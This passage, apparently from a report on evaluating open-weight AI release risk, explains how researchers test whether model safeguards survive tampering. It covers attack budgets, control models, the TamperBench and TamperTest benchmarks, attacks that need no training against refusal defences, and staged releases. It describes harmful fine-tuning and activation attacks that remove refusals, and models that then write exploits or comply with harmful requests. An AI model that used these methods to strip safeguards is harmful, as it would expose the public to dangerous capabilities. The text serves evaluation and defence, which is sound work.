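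3. Give the same fine-tunes to an unshaped model and to one that never learned the ability in question.
4. Vary the data, learning rate, optimiser, use of adapters and random seed.
5. Report the worst result as well as the mean.
6. Measure ordinary ability before and after each fine-tune.
7. Observe what the model does in realistic tasks, as well as asking about its values.

### The claim and the budget

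*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might use a published model into four groups. Ordinary users do not change the weights. Skilled developers run public fine-tuning tools on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

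A claim that the shaping holds should name the strongest group it covers. When the shaping blocks an ability, a claim that covers only the first two groups is weaker than it sounds, because a professional team can unlock the model and share a copy with those groups.

For steering and persistence, the people whose fine-tuning matters are mostly customers. A developer might claim that a model stays honest after fine-tuning on up to 20 million tokens of a customer's data, and can test this by fine-tuning the model on a random sample of real customers' datasets. If 40 such fine-tunes produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below about 7 per cent, since a rate of 7.2 per cent would give 40 clean results only one time in twenty. This calculation doesn't apply to attackers, because they deliberately look for a fine-tune that fails.

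An attack budget given only in steps is ambiguous because the number of tokens per step varies. The attack on the Deep Ignorance models used about 30,500 tokens per step, while TamperTest, a benchmark described below, uses at most about 16,400. A budget in dollars is easier for an outsider to judge. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

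The budget should cover the whole search, including failed attempts. An attacker who pays $10 per run and tries 40 combinations of settings spends $400. The next attacker pays $10 if the first has shared the settings, and nothing if the first has shared the weights.

### Two controls

The unshaped control is the same one that tests of persistence need, and it should differ from the shaped model only in the shaping.

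The second control, a model never trained on the subject, shows how long the ability takes to learn from scratch. Suppose an unprotected model reaches some level of dangerous knowledge after 20 steps of fine-tuning, the shaped model after 66, and the control after 500. The shaping has more than tripled the number of steps an attacker needs, but the shaped model still learns far faster than the control, so much of the knowledge is probably still in its weights.

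Training a control model from scratch without the relevant material is expensive, so most developers will have to use a small model. They can also test the method on invented material, such as the Charter rule, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automate much of this procedure for claims that a model will keep refusing harmful requests. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, including TAR.

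The benchmark has nine attacks. Two are harmless fine-tunes that may weaken safeguards by accident, six are harmful fine-tunes, and one disturbs the model's internal activations without changing its weights. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

A language model then graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the attacked model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the attacked model kept at least 90 per cent of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Without this limit, the search can select a model that has lost much of its general ability. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by one attack scored 18 per cent on the exam, down from 59.

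Hossain and colleagues compare models by two measures, the highest score in any attack and the mean score over the malicious attacks. The mean gives some idea of how long an attacker would have to search. The highest score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, including the five with defences. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the highest score ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 and the mean from 0.82 to 0.85. The most effective attack scored highest on 14 of the 21 models, so a developer who ran only that attack would have missed the worst case for the other seven.

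Some low scores reflect a lack of ability. The smallest Qwen base model had a mean score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the eight-billion-parameter version. Both refused about equally rarely, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 18 per cent on the exam, while the undefended model scored about 45 per cent. The TAR model often failed to answer with a letter, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24 per cent. The 90 per cent limit misses this problem because it compares each model with its own score before the attack, so a developer also has to compare the defended model with the undefended one.

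The choice of grader can change the conclusion too. When a general-purpose language model did the grading, a defence called CRL and the undefended model both had a mean of 0.85. With a grader trained for the task, CRL scored 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. Hossain and colleagues also read a small sample of answers themselves, which is a sensible check on any automatic grader.

If a tester picks the worst of 40 trials, meaning the one with the highest score, that score will usually be a little too high because the grading is noisy. The tester should therefore grade that model again on new prompts. Luck in training should still count towards the result, because an attacker can keep the luckiest run.

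Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ordinary abilities, but some worked against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the data were harmful. When they tuned one defence, Booster, for this weaker attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no tuned defence brought the score below 0.82. These results might therefore support a claim that Booster protects a model when a customer's data contain a few bad examples, but not a claim that it stops a determined attacker.

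These results concern refusals. TamperBench did not test models that lack dangerous knowledge, though its software allows such tests. It also reports a few attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones.

### A score for the whole fine-tune

A test that looks only at the end of an attack treats a model that fails at step 50 like one that holds out for 400 steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore measure the model every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. Safety S is one minus the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from WMDP. Capability C is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is

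TRI = (1/T) ∫ S(t)·C(t) dt

where t runs from 0 to T, the length of the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed leave out the factor 1/T, but their published scores, which lie between 0.145 and 0.358, make sense only as averages.

Suppose safety is 0.9 at the start of an attack, 0.6 halfway through and 0.3 at the end, while capability stays at 0.6. The products are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.18. The trapezoid rule joins these points with straight lines and averages the height under them:

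½ [ (0.54 + 0.36)/2 + (0.36 + 0.18)/2 ] = ½ (0.45 + 0.27) = 0.36

A model whose safety stayed at 0.6 throughout would also score 0.36. But the attacker keeps the final model, and a final safety of 0.3 is much worse than one of 0.6.

A more serious flaw is that the product can give a failed attack the same score as a successful one. A safe but broken model (safety 0.9, capability 0.2) scores 0.18, and so does a working model that gives the attacker what they want (safety 0.3, capability 0.6). Dahlgren and Muhamed allow a developer to weight the two factors differently, but this only changes which models tie. TamperBench separates these two models by limiting how much capability an attack can remove. If both started with a capability of 0.6, the attack on the first failed because it removed too much, and the attack on the second succeeded.

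Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with a score of 0.358, and the TAR version of Llama 3 came last, with 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. TAR's average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means that it answered about 8 per cent of the biosecurity questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, or a safety of about 0.75, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers. A safety score well above 0.75 is a warning sign of this problem.

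Small differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama 3 model with a defence called LAT scored 0.321, and the undefended baseline scored 0.316. The baseline was Llama 3.1, a later version, so it is not a proper control. In a separate check, halving the number of examples per step lowered the baseline's score from 0.314 to 0.292, more than the gap between the two models. Each test had only 100 questions. Dahlgren and Muhamed's claim that the ranking is robust is convincing only for large gaps, such as the one between Phi-3-Mini and TAR.

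The two curves, which show safety and capability at every measurement, are more informative than the score. If a developer publishes them, readers can see whether the model was ever both capable and unsafe.

Neither benchmark covers the last step of the procedure, because the experiments graded written answers and multiple-choice questions and did not give the model a task in which it had to act. This matters a great deal for a disposition such as honesty, since the Charter models gave similar answers in chat but behaved very differently when carrying out tasks.

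### Harm without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning tests can also miss simpler attacks, such as those Kuo and colleagues used against TAR and SEAM. They argue that many defences assume an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, when it may be enough to get past the model's refusals. When they included one of their attacks in the defence's training, the attacks succeeded only modestly less often.

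*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports the same weakness in three other models, including one that had gone through safety pretraining and one with a self-destructive safeguard. Attacks that required no training substantially increased harmful answers. The paper recommends that developers test a model against tampering with its prompts, internal representations and weights before they release it.

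These findings count most against methods that make a model refuse while leaving its knowledge in place. A tester should run the attacks first because they take few resources. If the safeguard fails against them, a long search over fine-tuning settings can add little further evidence against it.

### Deciding whether to publish

People routinely remove models' refusals, so a publisher has good reason to assume that someone will do this to its model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The figure counts uploads rather than users, many of whom may have legitimate purposes.

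The decision to publish a model depends first on what it could do without its safeguards. The developer needs strong evidence that the safeguards will hold if a determined attacker could make the model dangerous, but how long they last matters less if even such an attacker could not.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* applied this reasoning to gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the security tasks. They then compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

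The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The study did not show that gpt-oss resists tampering, and OpenAI's decision did not depend on showing this.

Such a study can still underestimate the danger, because an attacker with better data or a better method might extract more. Strictly, then, simulated tampering gives a lower limit on what an attacker could extract, though Tse and colleagues describe it as a way to get a tighter upper limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

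Comparing each new release with existing models can let danger build up. If each release may be 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases can raise the level by 63 per cent, even though every one passed. Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up and recommend that developers review the threshold periodically. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, does not rise with each release.

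In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. That summer, Thinking Machines Lab reported such a test for its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence behind the release: internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. According to NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, the evaluations included versions with their refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

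Tse and colleagues propose requiring worst-case fine-tuning before any frontier release. They sort the results into three zones. In the green zone, the model poses an acceptable risk even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and finally released the weights. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic later tested the model and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. Staging gave the developer time to evaluate the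 model but could not make the safeguards last once the weights were public.

Thinking Machines Lab also planned to release its next model in stages. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) announced that customers could immediately use and fine-tune the model through the company's own service. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests were complete.
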